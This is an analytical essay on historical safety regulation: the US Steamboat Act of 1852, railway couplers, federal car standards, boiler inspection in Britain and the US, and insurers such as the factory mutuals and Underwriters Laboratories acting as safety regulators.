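In August 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. The new Act placed salaried inspectors of hulls and boilers at the main river ports, under nine supervising inspectors appointed by the President. The local inspectors had to test every boiler each year at one and a half times its working pressure. For a new high-pressure boiler of the standard size, the working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Manufacturers had to stamp their boiler plates with their name and the quality of the iron. Boats needed a water supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which in effect made the doctor pump or something like it compulsory.

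The Act addressed the weaknesses of the 1838 law. Owners still paid between $20 and $35 a year, but the money went to the Treasury, so no inspector lost income by failing a boat. An owner whose boat failed inspection could not try another port until he had fixed the fault. An inspector who knowingly signed a false certificate faced a fine or six months in prison. Engineers and pilots needed a licence, which the inspectors could revoke, and anyone who tied down a safety valve risked eighteen months in prison.

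Many of the western owners wanted a public inspectorate and pressed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and his colleagues suggest that they may have wanted licensing partly because owners were tempted to hire cheap, unqualified men as long as competitors did the same. Voluntary schemes have the same free-rider problem, and here some of the firms asked the state to solve it. In return, the owners got rid of the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, so a sudden fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain what followed.

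Langlois and his colleagues regressed the logarithm of the explosion rate on time, the average age of the fleet, the crowding of the boats, and a marker for the years from 1853 onwards. The marker's coefficient is −1.049, which means explosions were about 65 per cent less frequent than the other factors would predict (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). For deaths, the reduction is about 83 per cent. As a check, the researchers started the marker in other years. It had no significant effect when it started in 1848 or 1850, and a weaker effect when it started in 1854 or 1856 than in 1853.

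They also projected the pre-law trend into the years after the law. The actual explosion rate for 1853–60 averaged 63 per cent below this projection. The projection implies about 131 explosions over the eight years, but there were 47.

The gap between the projected and actual rates narrowed from 77 per cent in 1853 to 42 per cent in 1860, because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate stayed roughly level. If the projection is right, unregulated boats would have become as safe by the mid-1860s, and the law brought that improvement forward by about a decade. But the projection assumes that the rate would have fallen by about an eighth every year, and it had not fallen like that since 1839. If the rate had instead stayed at its 1847–51 level, the law's effect would be nearer 74 per cent, with no sign of fading. The second assumption seems more realistic, though nobody can observe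 what the rate would have been without the law.

### Could something else have done it?

The most obvious rival explanation is the doctor pump, which came into wide use just before 1852, along with clearer glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads. Pumps that spread gradually should have reduced explosions gradually, but explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853. The law also required a reliable supply of water, so it probably forced owners who had not yet bought a pump to install one or an equivalent. The pump and the law are therefore not really separate causes. The series cannot show how many of those owners would have bought a pump anyway by, say, 1856.

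The suddenness of the fall also makes it harder to credit the law. Langlois and his colleagues give particular credit to the pressure tests, but *Scientific American* reported in August 1853, in *Steamboat Inspectors*, that inspectors still lacked proper instruments. The U.S. Congress had already passed a resolution allowing inspectors to give owners more time to comply when the delay was not the owners' fault. Pressure tests are therefore unlikely to explain all of the first year's improvement. The licensing provisions had taken effect immediately, and some owners may have repaired their boilers before they were inspected. Or 1853 may just have been a lucky year, in which case the seven low years after it are better evidence.

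In August 1853 an engineer who had lobbied for the Act wrote a letter to the same magazine, published as *The New Steamboat Law*. He believed that no passengers had died on the Mississippi system since January, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. He had an obvious interest in the result, but the series records only about ten deaths from explosions in all of 1853.

Not everything the new inspectorate did was useful. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the history of the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy with a low melting point to warn of an overheated boiler. The Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855, but it apparently worked badly. Engineers called it a "humbug", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. The inspectors' powers were also limited. After an explosion in 1858, they could take away the engineer's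 licence, but as Scientific American's *The Recent Steamboat Explosions* explained, they had no authority over the captain or the mate, who needed no licence.

The paper is marked as a first draft and contains small errors. Two of its tables give different rates for 1854 and 1856. A test of whether the whole pattern changed after 1852 appears to subtract a figure that it should add. Correcting this would lower the test statistic from 5.3 to about 3.9, still above the 2.7 needed for significance. These errors don't overturn the main result, but eight years and 47 explosions are a small sample for a regression with several variables.

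A better comparison would be between boats covered by the 1852 Act and those outside it. The Act exempted ferries and tugs, and boats without passengers stayed under the 1838 rules for many years. If explosions on those boats fell just as fast, better technology was the likely cause, but if they did not, the case for the law would be much stronger. Langlois and his colleagues do not separate the two groups.

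Deaths are a less reliable measure than explosions because a single disaster can outweigh years of progress. In 1865, five years after the series ends, a boiler exploded on the *Sultana* near Memphis. The inspection service had certified the boat for 376 passengers, but about 2,300 people were aboard, including many Union soldiers recently released from Confederate prisons. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia article, puts the dead at over 1,500. Adding those deaths to the total for 1853–60 would raise the average from 0.03 to about 0.10 per million person-miles, almost exactly the rate before the law. The *Sultana* was a wartime exception, and its operators had ignored the certificate, but the size of the fall in deaths still depends heavily on where the series stops.

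The series also leaves out every death that did not involve a boiler. Scientific American's tally for 1860 has 487 people killed on steamers, at least 308 of them in collisions.

### Were the boats safe enough before 1852?

The steamboat owners' record looks good when judged by its trend, at least until about 1840. Whether the level of harm was acceptable depends on the comparison. Steamboat boiler explosions killed about 0.10 people per million person-miles in 1847–51, and American road accidents killed 0.105 per million vehicle-miles in 1943–47. The units differ and the steamboat figure covers only explosions, but the two risks were of the same order of magnitude, and few people in the 1940s thought the risk of driving intolerable.

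Steamboat owners largely neglected a precaution that was available to them. In 1840 the Senate committee described the pressure test as the only practicable way of finding hidden weakness in a boiler. Owners could have ordered the test at any time, but inspectors hardly ever used it until a law required it in 1852.

The James Madison Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, used steamboats and railroads to argue that America should "try first" with artificial intelligence too. The figures give that argument some support, since the industry did learn a great deal by trying. But the learning slowed while the accident rate was still about four times what it would be once inspectors arrived.

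### Railway couplers

American railways had a private standard for coupling freight cars before the law required one. The old coupler was a loose iron link held by a pin, and a brakeman had to step between moving cars to guide the link. Many lost fingers or hands, or were killed. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler with hooked jaws that locked when two cars met. The Master Car Builders' Association, through which the railways' car officials set common designs, adopted this type as its standard in 1887. But the association could not force railways to use it, and in 1893 only a minority of freight cars had automatic couplers.

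Railways had two reasons to delay fitting new couplers to freight cars. The cars travelled on other companies' lines across the country, so a railway that paid for new couplers got little benefit until its rivals had them too, and joining an old coupler to a new one was awkward and dangerous. The injuries also cost the companies little, because courts generally held that a brakeman had accepted the ordinary risks of his job. Passenger trains had air brakes and safer couplers much earlier. Accidents on those trains killed customers, and newspapers covered these deaths heavily, although Langlois and colleagues note that as late as 1900 ten times as many employees as passengers were killed.

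The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 made automatic couplers compulsory on trains in interstate commerce. It also required enough power brakes for the driver to control the train without men running along the roofs to turn brake wheels by hand. The railways had until 1898 to comply, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, later extended the deadline to 1900. According to the commission's figures, coupling accidents killed or injured nearly 11,000 workers in 1892 and just over 2,000 in 1902, although the workforce had grown by more than a third. Coupling deaths fell from more than 400 in 1893 to fewer than 200 in 1902.

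This is stronger evidence than the steamboat series in one respect, because railway work had many other dangers that a coupler could not affect. Coupling accidents, which the new hardware addressed, fell sharply. Over the same period, total deaths among railway employees rose from about 2,700 to nearly 3,000, though the death rate fell modestly because the workforce grew. A general improvement in care or reporting should have reduced the other accidents about as much as coupling accidents.

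The coupler is therefore the likely cause, but it is unclear how much credit the law deserves. More and more new cars came with the standard coupler, and the old cars would eventually have worn out. The Act also changed liability, since a worker hurt by an illegally equipped car was no longer considered to have accepted the risk. Its most important contribution was probably a common deadline. The trade association's engineers had solved the technical problem by 1887, but they had no way to make every railway spend the money at about the same time.

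### Cars after 1966

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards took effect at the start of 1968, and covered such things as seat belts, brakes, and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver. Langlois and his colleagues reprint a long series of deaths from the National Safety Council, a private safety organisation. Expressed per 100 million vehicle-miles, it runs as follows:

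| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|
| 1923–27 | 18.2 |
| 1943–47 | 10.5 |
| 1957 | 6.0 |
| 1967 | 5.5 |
| 1977 | 3.4 |
| 1987 | 2.6 |

The estimated effect of the federal standards depends on which earlier period is used to project the death rate. The rate fell by less than 1 per cent a year in the decade before the standards and by almost 5 per cent a year in the decade after. If the slow decline of 1957–67 had continued, the rate in 1977 would have been about 5.1, which implies that the standards reduced deaths by a third. But between the mid-1940s and 1957, also without federal standards, the rate had fallen by between 4 and 5 per cent a year. Projecting that pace forward from 1967 gives about 3.4 for 1977, almost exactly the actual rate, which implies that the standards hardly reduced deaths at all.

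The economist Sam Peltzman made a far more careful version of the second argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Peltzman fitted a model to the years 1947–65, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, driving speed and the share of young drivers, and used it to predict how many deaths there would have been without the standards. Actual deaths after 1966 were about as high as predicted. Peltzman suggested that drivers who feel better protected, for example by seat belts, drive less carefully, so fewer occupants die in each accident but there are more accidents and more pedestrians are killed.

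Critics attacked Peltzman's forecast more than his claim about driver psychology. In 1977 Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, objected to the choice of variables and said that Peltzman had mixed regulated cars with motorcycles and other vehicles that the standards did not cover. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that reasonable changes to the form of the equation could turn Peltzman's result into a substantial saving of lives, so the forecast cannot support a confident conclusion either way.

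Robertson's later work avoids much of this problem by comparing cars of different model years on the same roads at the same time. Cars built to the federal standards had clearly lower occupant death rates and did not kill more pedestrians. Old cars may have had poorer or more reckless drivers, which would exaggerate the benefit. But fuel prices, speed limits and general attitudes to driving, which distort a national series, affected old and new cars alike. The 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, for example, was introduced in 1974, in the middle of the decade in which the standards are supposed to have reduced deaths. Some drivers probably offset part of the benefit of a safer car by driving less carefully, but this evidence makes it unlikely that they offset all of it.

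Carmakers also faced some compulsion before 1966. Several states passed seat-belt laws in the early 1960s, and most American manufacturers then made front lap belts standard from the 1964 model year. Modelling those years as unregulated therefore means treating precautions that legislators had already begun to demand as the industry's own initiative.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which writes the federal standards, estimated the 2024 death rate at 1.20 per 100 million vehicle-miles, less than a quarter of the 1967 rate. Belt-use laws, campaigns against drunk driving, better roads, faster emergency care and insurers' crash tests have also come in or improved since the 1966 Act, so the Act can't be credited with the whole fall. The agency's researchers estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through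 seat belts. That total includes devices that manufacturers fitted before any federal standard required them.

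## Voluntary inspection of factory boilers in Britain and the United States

By the early 1850s the British Parliament had passed safety laws for locomotives and passenger steamships, but not for factory boilers. For most of the next half-century, factory owners could choose whether to pay a private inspector to examine their boilers. Voluntary inspection was therefore tested with almost no government inspection alongside it.

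*The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) draws on official papers. Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and rarely burst. High-pressure boilers were more economical but much more dangerous, and many of their owners knew little about them. Attendants sometimes put bricks on a safety valve to raise the pressure. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

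Recorded deaths rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s. Better recording explains some of the increase, and the use of steam was spreading, but deaths rose faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. American steamboats got safer per mile over much of the same period.

The law gave boiler owners little reason to worry. Factory inspectors had no authority over boilers. The only official inquiry was a coroner's inquest, which took place only if someone had died and nearly always ended in a verdict of accidental death. Few injured workers could afford to sue, and those who did usually lost if a fellow employee had been at fault. A boilermaker told a parliamentary committee that nobody seemed to suffer much "except those who are hurt by the explosion". In 1871 an engineer told the same committee that he knew of no boiler owner who had been sued under the 1846 Act, which let families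 claim for a death.

### The Manchester association

William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who made boilers and often gave evidence after explosions, proposed regular inspection in 1851 and was then willing to put it under local or national government. By 1853, according to the biography reproduced by Electric Scotland, he preferred to leave it to the owners, who wanted to control their own boilers without government interference. After an explosion at Rochdale killed ten people in 1854, Fairbairn and his allies invited 635 steam users to form an association. They had enrolled 271 when they formally founded it in January 1855, and it later became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Fairbairn described safety as its main object, but he also wanted to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

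Firms within 35 miles of Manchester could join the association for £2, plus 30 shillings (£1.50) a year for each boiler. An inspector visited regularly and wrote a report, and the owner received a copy. The inspector could only give advice, not order a repair or shut a boiler down. If a boiler he had passed blew up, the association paid nothing.

That last rule lost the association customers. From 1859 commercial companies offered inspection and insurance together. Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association* records that Robert Longridge, the association's first chief inspector, left in 1858. By 1871 he was writing the annual report of one of these rivals. The association's committee objected to insurance because of moral hazard, but in 1864, under pressure from its competitors, the association began to guarantee the boilers it inspected. By the 1870s the guarantee covered up to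 £300 of damage to the boiler and nearby property, but not fire damage, deaths or injuries.

The guarantee put little of the association's money at risk. About one British boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, and at that rate a £300 guarantee cost three shillings per boiler per year. By 1874 the association was collecting nearly £2 per boiler. An organisation interested only in avoiding payouts would have had little reason to inspect, and some commercial insurers apparently didn't. Owners often took out a nominal policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, but the insurer's expected loss was only about a shilling a year, and it sometimes decided that a visit was not worth the trouble. Steam users ran the association for one another, without shareholders, and this probably did more than the guarantee to keep its inspectors at work.

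### Who joined and who didn't

Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that private bodies inspected fewer than 20,000 boilers in 1870. Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers, so fewer than one in five, and perhaps fewer than one in ten, were independently inspected. Bartrip found that private inspection had a good safety record but never controlled explosions, because it was voluntary. A witness told Parliament that the firms that paid for inspection were those whose managers already cared about safety and kept their boilers in good order.

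Low membership limited how many explosions even perfect inspection could prevent. If inspectors covered a fifth of all boilers and prevented every explosion among them, the national total would fall by about a fifth, assuming those boilers would otherwise have been as dangerous as the rest. It would fall by less if the first to join were careful owners, whose boilers were already safer.

Inspectors also had trouble with the owners who did join. The chairman of Hiller's company said that it could not condemn a dangerous boiler, only refuse to renew the policy. He knew of boilers that stayed in use after the company turned them away, sometimes with disastrous results. Many clients did not want to lose production by stopping a boiler for examination, so the company had to either cancel the policy or inspect only the outside.

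Most owners went without inspection, a fairly cheap precaution at 30 shillings a year, so the trade as a whole failed the precaution test. In *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), Marten counted 219 British explosions over about four years, which killed 315 people. He attributed 95 to faulty construction or repair, 62 to faults that only periodic examination could reveal, 54 to things a careful attendant should have prevented, and 8 to outside or uncertain causes. In his view, examination would have detected nearly all the faults in the first three groups. Marten was chief engineer of an inspection company and had an interest in saying so, but his largest single cause was worn, corroded or burnt plates, damage that an inspector inside a boiler can often see. Many owners, he wrote, did not believe in examination enough to arrange it.

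### Keeping the government out

In 1869 three MPs introduced a bill requiring the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, to register and inspect every boiler in the country. The Manchester association petitioned against it and proposed that engineers should give evidence at inquests instead. Hiller wrote that government inspection would be expensive and would hold back improvements in design. Directors of another insurer travelled to London to lobby MPs, and the sponsors withdrew the bill in August without a debate.

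Parliament then set up a select committee, whose chairman, John Hick, also sat on the Manchester association's committee. Four of the select committee's members were cotton spinners. In 1871 it rejected compulsory inspection, partly because owners might stop feeling responsible for their boilers. Private inspection carried the same risk, since Fairbairn had told the committee that nobody was to blame if an inspected boiler exploded. The committee wanted stronger liability instead. Owners would have to prove that an explosion was beyond their control, and injured workers could recover damages even when a fellow employee was at fault. Bartrip points out that these changes would have brought the inspection companies more business. A bill to enact the main proposals ran out of parliamentary time.

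Hugh Mason, the association's president, sponsored the Boiler Explosions Act, which finally passed in 1882. It required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to hold inquiries into them. It did not require inspections or licences for attendants, which trade unions had demanded since 1875. Union-backed bills for compulsory inspection, licensing or insurance all failed during the 1880s, largely because the private inspection bodies opposed them.

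Bartrip concludes that the association's work almost certainly delayed government intervention. The government's own reluctance also contributed. In 1855 officials told a coroner that large companies would surely prevent accidents that cost them so much, and in the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each insisted that boilers were the other's responsibility. The voluntary scheme reached only a minority of boilers, probably the safer ones, but it gave reluctant ministers a reason not to regulate the rest.

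### Why deaths fell

Deaths began to fall from about 1870, while the number of boilers kept growing. Yearly averages from Bartrip's tables show the change:

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840–49 | 10 | 21 | 2.0 |
| 1850–59 | 25 | 49 | 2.0 |
| 1860–69 | 48 | 71 | 1.5 |
| 1878–81 | 43 | 51 | 1.2 |
| 1882–85 | 39 | 31 | 0.8 |

Between the 1860s and the early 1880s, deaths from boiler explosions fell by more than half, but the number of explosions fell by only a fifth. The actual fall in explosions may have been larger, because after 1882 owners had to report even those that hurt nobody.

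Private inspection is one possible cause, but inspectors covered too few boilers in 1870 to explain a change of this size unless their coverage grew very quickly. In 1874 the Manchester association was inspecting only 2,689 boilers. Better construction is at least as plausible a cause. Mild steel, which is stronger under tension, began to replace wrought iron in 1865, and drilled rivet holes and machine riveting became normal in the 1870s. Medical care also improved, so more of the injured may have survived. The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 made it easier for workers to claim damages, and deaths were lower in the years that followed, though much of the difference comes from the 71 deaths in 1880 itself. Bartrip does not try to estimate how much each cause contributed, and the figures are too crude for anyone to do so.

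The explosion rate may not have improved. Hansard records that in June 1895 the President of the Board of Trade, James Bryce, told the House of Commons that about one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. He assumed there were 150,000 to 200,000 boilers, because nobody had counted them. An Act of 1890 had extended official inquiries to boilers in homes, ships and mines, so the later count of explosions may have covered more types of boiler than the earlier one. Bryce declined to promise a compulsory inspection bill, citing the enormous amount of work it would give the state and the 1871 committee's view that inspection could not prevent many explosions.

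Parliament made examination compulsory in 1901 through the Factory and Workshop Act, which required a competent person to examine every factory boiler at least once every fourteen months. Private inspectors could continue to do the work.

### Hartford's inspectors

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combined service of inspection and insurance to the United States in 1866 and had no American competitor for seventeen years. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for insurers from about 1916, the company's founders had little British experience to go on, so they set prices mostly by judgement. They charged between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the sum insured, with a minimum of $30 a year. Cover of $4,000 for a plant with two boilers might cost $40.

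By Fitch's time, boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. He thought this worthwhile because losses fell when insurers inspected properly, and an insurer that cut back risked a rise in claims larger than its savings. In 1915 Hartford's inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which they classed 22,077 as dangerous. The dangerous defects included 453 overloaded safety valves and 40 boilers with no pressure gauge. Most of the dangerous defects would probably not have caused an explosion that year, so these figures don't measure how many explosions the inspectors prevented. But they show that even insured owners, who may have been more careful than most, were running boilers with serious faults.

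Many boilers remained dangerous. Hartford's own records for 1880, reprinted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 explosions across the country, slightly more than ASME counted. They killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other group. Fitch still found a high accident rate at such mills 35 years later and blamed it partly on poor care.

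Hartford usually had little money at stake in a catastrophe. Until a few years before Fitch wrote, insurers considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler enough. That amount gave them a reason to prevent ordinary explosions, but it hardly reflected the damage a boiler could do under a crowded factory.

### The inspected boiler at Brockton

On the morning of 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the wooden building collapsed and caught fire with workers trapped inside, and 58 people died. Fitch puts the property loss at about $250,000.

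The boiler had been inspected and insured since it was made in 1891. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), an article in Hartford's own magazine, The Locomotive, reports that the company's inspector examined the inside on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced the boiler safe. It apparently stood idle from then until the day before the explosion.

The likely cause was a crack in a lap joint, where rivets held the overlapping edges of the boiler plate together. Pressure flexes the metal at such a joint, and a crack can start on the hidden surface between the two layers. Until the crack breaks through, it does not leak, and nobody can see it from inside or outside the boiler. At the inquest, two state inspectors and three insurance company inspectors agreed that no known test would have revealed such a crack. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said the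 moral blame lay with whoever had devised this type of boiler.

Hartford had an interest in the crack being undetectable, but the evidence mostly supports that explanation. A 2005 National Board account says that the boiler overheated, but a safety plug that should have melted if the water ran low was intact after the explosion. The same account says that the factory's chief engineer had distrusted the old boiler and used it only reluctantly, so he may have had a better sense of the danger than the inspection report conveyed. American Machinist described a case similar to Brockton, in which another well-kept boiler exploded and killed a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

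Examining each boiler more carefully would probably not have saved the factory, because the design had a known but hidden weakness. The trade needed to stop using that design. The Locomotive called lap-joint cracks "well-known sources of danger", yet Hartford had insured this boiler for years. It could have refused to cover large lap-joint boilers, but by then thousands were in use, and a competitor might have taken the business. A rule that applied to every manufacturer avoided that problem.

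### From Massachusetts to South Carolina

Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 after another fatal explosion at a shoe factory in Lynn, despite manufacturers' complaints about government interference. ASME's national code followed in 1915. It required butt joints on boiler shells more than 36 inches across, which would have included the 72-inch Brockton boiler. In a butt joint, the plate edges meet without overlapping, and the maker rivets metal strips over the seam.

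Boiler explosions continued under public rules. In December 1910 a boiler exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, killing 17 people. A state inspector had approved it that year for a pressure of 70 pounds per square inch, but a faulty gauge let the pressure rise too high.

South Carolina did not adopt a boiler law until 2005. Over thirty years, 27 legislators sponsored 20 bills, and businesses that used pressure equipment opposed them. Under the state's rules, a single senator could block a bill. The National Board credits the success partly to a compromise that left out pressure vessels other than boilers. While the bill was before the legislature, an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis, and his family lobbied for the bill. The governor let it become law in May without his signature. ASME's count of 49 adopting states seems to predate the law.

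The South Carolina law made inspection compulsory but still relies heavily on private inspectors. An owner can satisfy it with an insurer's certificate that the boiler has passed an inspection. The state can fine owners up to $5,000 for each violation and can shut down an unsafe boiler that was badly installed or repaired.

### Did inspection work, or did careful owners choose it?

Explosion figures from before and after each state adopted the code would help to answer this, but nobody seems to have published them. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding but gives no numbers. South Carolina could not have supplied figures from before adoption, because without a law nobody there had to report accidents. Supporters of the bill complained that they had no statistics to show legislators.

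The British figures allow only a rough comparison. Bryce's estimate implies between 75 and 100 explosions a year in 1895. Moggridge, in *Report to Board of Trade*, counts 68 in 1913–14, after examination had become compulsory in factories. More than half of those involved steam pipes, ovens, pans and other equipment rather than boilers in the ordinary sense. The fall is modest, and its significance is unclear without the number of boilers in use. Of the 68 explosions, 29 involved equipment under inspection, and 14 of these had a cause other than a material defect. Another 13 involved equipment that no competent person had examined for several years.

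The private bodies could easily have shown that their boilers were safer than average. At a national rate of one explosion per 2,000 boilers a year, about 6,000 boiler-years without an explosion would have been enough, and the Manchester association accumulated that many boiler-years every two or three years in the 1870s. But nobody could have determined from such a record how much of the difference was due to inspection and how much to the members' own habits.

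New Zealand's figures avoid the difficulty because government inspectors there examined boilers whether or not the owners were careful. *Machinery Inspection*, a newspaper report from around 1900, gives the chief inspector's count of 38,976 boiler inspections and one explosion in ten years. If each inspection represents about one boiler in use for a year, the British rate would have produced about 19 explosions. New Zealand's boilers may have been newer, its officials were judging their own work, and Britain may have counted smaller accidents. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that inspection itself prevented explosions.

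American locomotives support the same conclusion. Their boilers were mostly uninsured and had an extremely bad accident record. A few years before Fitch wrote, the Interstate Commerce Commission began requiring its approval for their design, construction and inspection, and he noticed that explosions fell within a year or two. That is a short period, and he gives no numbers. But inspection probably did the most good among owners who had not chosen it. If so, much of the inspection under Britain's voluntary scheme went to the boilers that needed it least.

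## Insurers as safety regulators for fire, ships, cars and computer security

Britain's boiler inspection bodies reached few owners and had little money at stake in each boiler. New England mill owners built a stronger arrangement against fire, in which the policyholders owned the insurer and it covered the whole factory.

### The factory mutuals

Zachariah Allen, a textile manufacturer in Rhode Island, took steps to protect his mill from fire and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, according to FM's *Our history*. In 1835 Allen and other owners founded the mutual company that grew into FM. It would insure only well-protected factories and return any premium left over at the end of the policy to its members.

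More such companies followed. *The Prevention of Loss by Fire* (Atkinson, 1900) is an insider's account, as Edward Atkinson had run the Boston company since 1878. The companies charged three-quarters of what stock companies, which were owned by outside investors, charged for the same property. Members promised to pay several times their premium if losses were very heavy, but between 1850 and 1900 no company in the group had to ask them to. Great fires in Chicago and Boston bankrupted many stock insurers in the early 1870s.

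The mutuals chose their members, so these results don't prove that the mutuals prevented fires. They avoided crowded city districts, and in his first two years Atkinson cancelled a large amount of insurance on mills that he could not bring up to standard. The better evidence concerns particular causes of fire in the mills that stayed insured.

Atkinson tabulated thirty years of fires and found that broken lanterns were a leading cause. His staff could not find a single safe lantern in use, so they worked with a manufacturer for five years to produce a cheap, safe one. After that, lanterns caused no large loss. Fires also started because some lubricating oils gave off flammable vapour when a bearing ran hot. Atkinson told the makers of these oils that he would warn every member against them. They threatened to sue, but a year later he could not find the dangerous oil on the market when he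 wanted some for an experiment. Paper mills had burned far more often than other mills until the mutuals raised their rates and persuaded owners to build them differently. In the next ten years no paper mill cost Atkinson's company more than $5,000. He was describing his own achievements, and dropping bad mills would have helped, but selection alone seems unlikely to have removed one cause of fire after another.

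Automatic sprinklers were the most important change. Each one opens when heated, so the water goes where the fire is. The older system of perforated pipes depended on somebody opening a valve, and it soaked the whole floor. Dana's *Automatic Sprinkler Protection* (1919) describes a fire at the Flint Mill in Fall River in 1882, when pipes on three floors needed more water than the mill could supply. The mill burned down, at a loss of about $569,000.

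A sprinkler system cost about 1 per cent of the value of the property it protected. In 1878 Atkinson's company collected $366,000 on $43 million of insurance, or about 0.85 per cent a year, so sprinklers cost little more than one year's premium. Before then the mutuals had paid them almost no attention, though a few manufacturers had installed them on their own initiative. Two of Atkinson's fellow insurers opposed the idea outright, but he insisted on making sprinklers a condition of insurance. More than half the work was complete within ten years and all of it within twenty. In a passage reprinted in *Yale Readings in Insurance*, he reports that since then every fire that began to spread across a factory floor had caused only moderate loss.

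In 1875 a committee of the national association of stock companies praised the sprinkler as a device that "cannot go to sleep or make blunders", but Dana found that the companies then did little about it for about ten years. He thought the lower premiums they eventually offered for sprinklered buildings did more than anything else to spread the device. Both kinds of insurer could therefore improve safety, but the mutuals acted sooner, probably because their owners kept the savings.

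The mutuals insured buildings, machinery and stock, but not workers. In January 1860 the Pemberton Mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, collapsed because of a defective iron post and then caught fire, killing around a hundred people. Atkinson mentions that the disaster led to his company's only legal dispute over a claim. The insurers questioned whether they owed anything for a mill that had fallen down before it burned, and they settled for the property's value after the collapse but before the fire. A sprinkler that saves a mill will usually save the people in it, but a fire insurer had much less reason to worry about a weak post.

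### Underwriters Laboratories and the electrical code

Electric lighting brought a new hazard into the mills around 1880. The first installations used bare wires, and Atkinson recalls very frequent fires in the first year, until his engineers wrote rules for wiring. Other insurers and electrical associations wrote their own rules, and by 1895 Americans were using five electrical codes. Delegates from these bodies met in New York in 1896 to agree on a single code. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the stock insurers' association, published it the next year as the National Electrical Code. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which insurers had helped found in 1896, took it over in 1911.

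Insurers also needed to know whether a particular switch or cable was safe. They sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. In 1894 he persuaded Chicago insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1901 UL took over most sprinkler testing for the stock companies. Until then, they had left the work to local boards, which approved different devices in different parts of the country. Manufacturers pay UL to test their products, and products that pass may carry its label.

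Neither UL nor the NFPA could force builders to follow their standards, but cities wrote the electrical code into their ordinances and appointed inspectors to enforce it. Cheit found in *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) that the code had the force of law in most of the country and that many municipal building codes also required compliance with UL's standards. Large retailers put private safety standards into their purchase orders, so a manufacturer could hardly sell an electrical appliance without the UL label.

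Cities had reason to regulate crowded districts, which the mutuals avoided because a careful owner there might have a dangerous neighbour he could not control. A city could make both owners follow the code. As with steam boilers, private engineers wrote the rules and public officials extended them to people who would never have followed them voluntarily.

### Private and public standards compared

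Cheit also tested whether private standards were weaker than public ones. He looked for hazards that both a private body and a federal agency had written standards for, and studied four pairs of standards in detail.

| Hazard | Private body | Federal agency | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions in grain elevators | NFPA | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Only the agency set a limit on settled dust |
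| Fumes from unvented gas heaters | American Gas Association's laboratories and an industry committee | Consumer Product Safety Commission | The agency set a date for fitting an automatic shut-off |
| Fires from wood stoves | UL | Consumer Product Safety Commission | UL covered the stove itself, and the agency added a labelling rule |
| Fires on aircraft | NFPA | Federal Aviation Administration | Both covered extinguishers, but only the agency dealt with smoke detectors |

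The public standards were generally stricter. Cheit deliberately chose private bodies with good reputations and left out standards written by trade associations alone, so the comparison probably makes private standards look better than they typically are.

Dust explosions in American grain-handling plants killed 146 people between 1976 and 1987. The first blast is often small, but it shakes settled dust into the air, and a layer a hundredth of an inch thick is enough to carry the flame through the building. The National Fire Protection Association's standard dealt with sparks, overheated bearings and other sources of ignition. It did not require owners to keep dust below a set level, because the industry regarded cleaning as a matter for management. Some firms that already had their own cleaning rules strongly opposed putting the same rules in an outside standard.

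The NFPA had nevertheless written its standard more than fifty years before the federal agency considered one, and the agency then took almost ten years to finish its own. Cheit thought some of the NFPA's engineering provisions were unreasonably strict by the tests people apply to government rules. He explains the mixture by saying that engineers, who tended to be cautious, settled the technical questions, while managers defended their freedom to run the plant.

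The gas heaters could fill a closed room with carbon monoxide. The Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that they killed up to 70 people a year, which the industry disputed. Since 1961, European heaters had used a device that shut off the gas when oxygen ran low. An American industry committee began to follow the technology in 1972, but the device was still optional in 1978. Manufacturers feared that they would lose lawsuits if they fitted the device and it later failed. Without it, they thought, a court would probably blame the customer for not opening a window. Whether or not they were right about the law, the fear of liability discouraged them from adopting a safety device.

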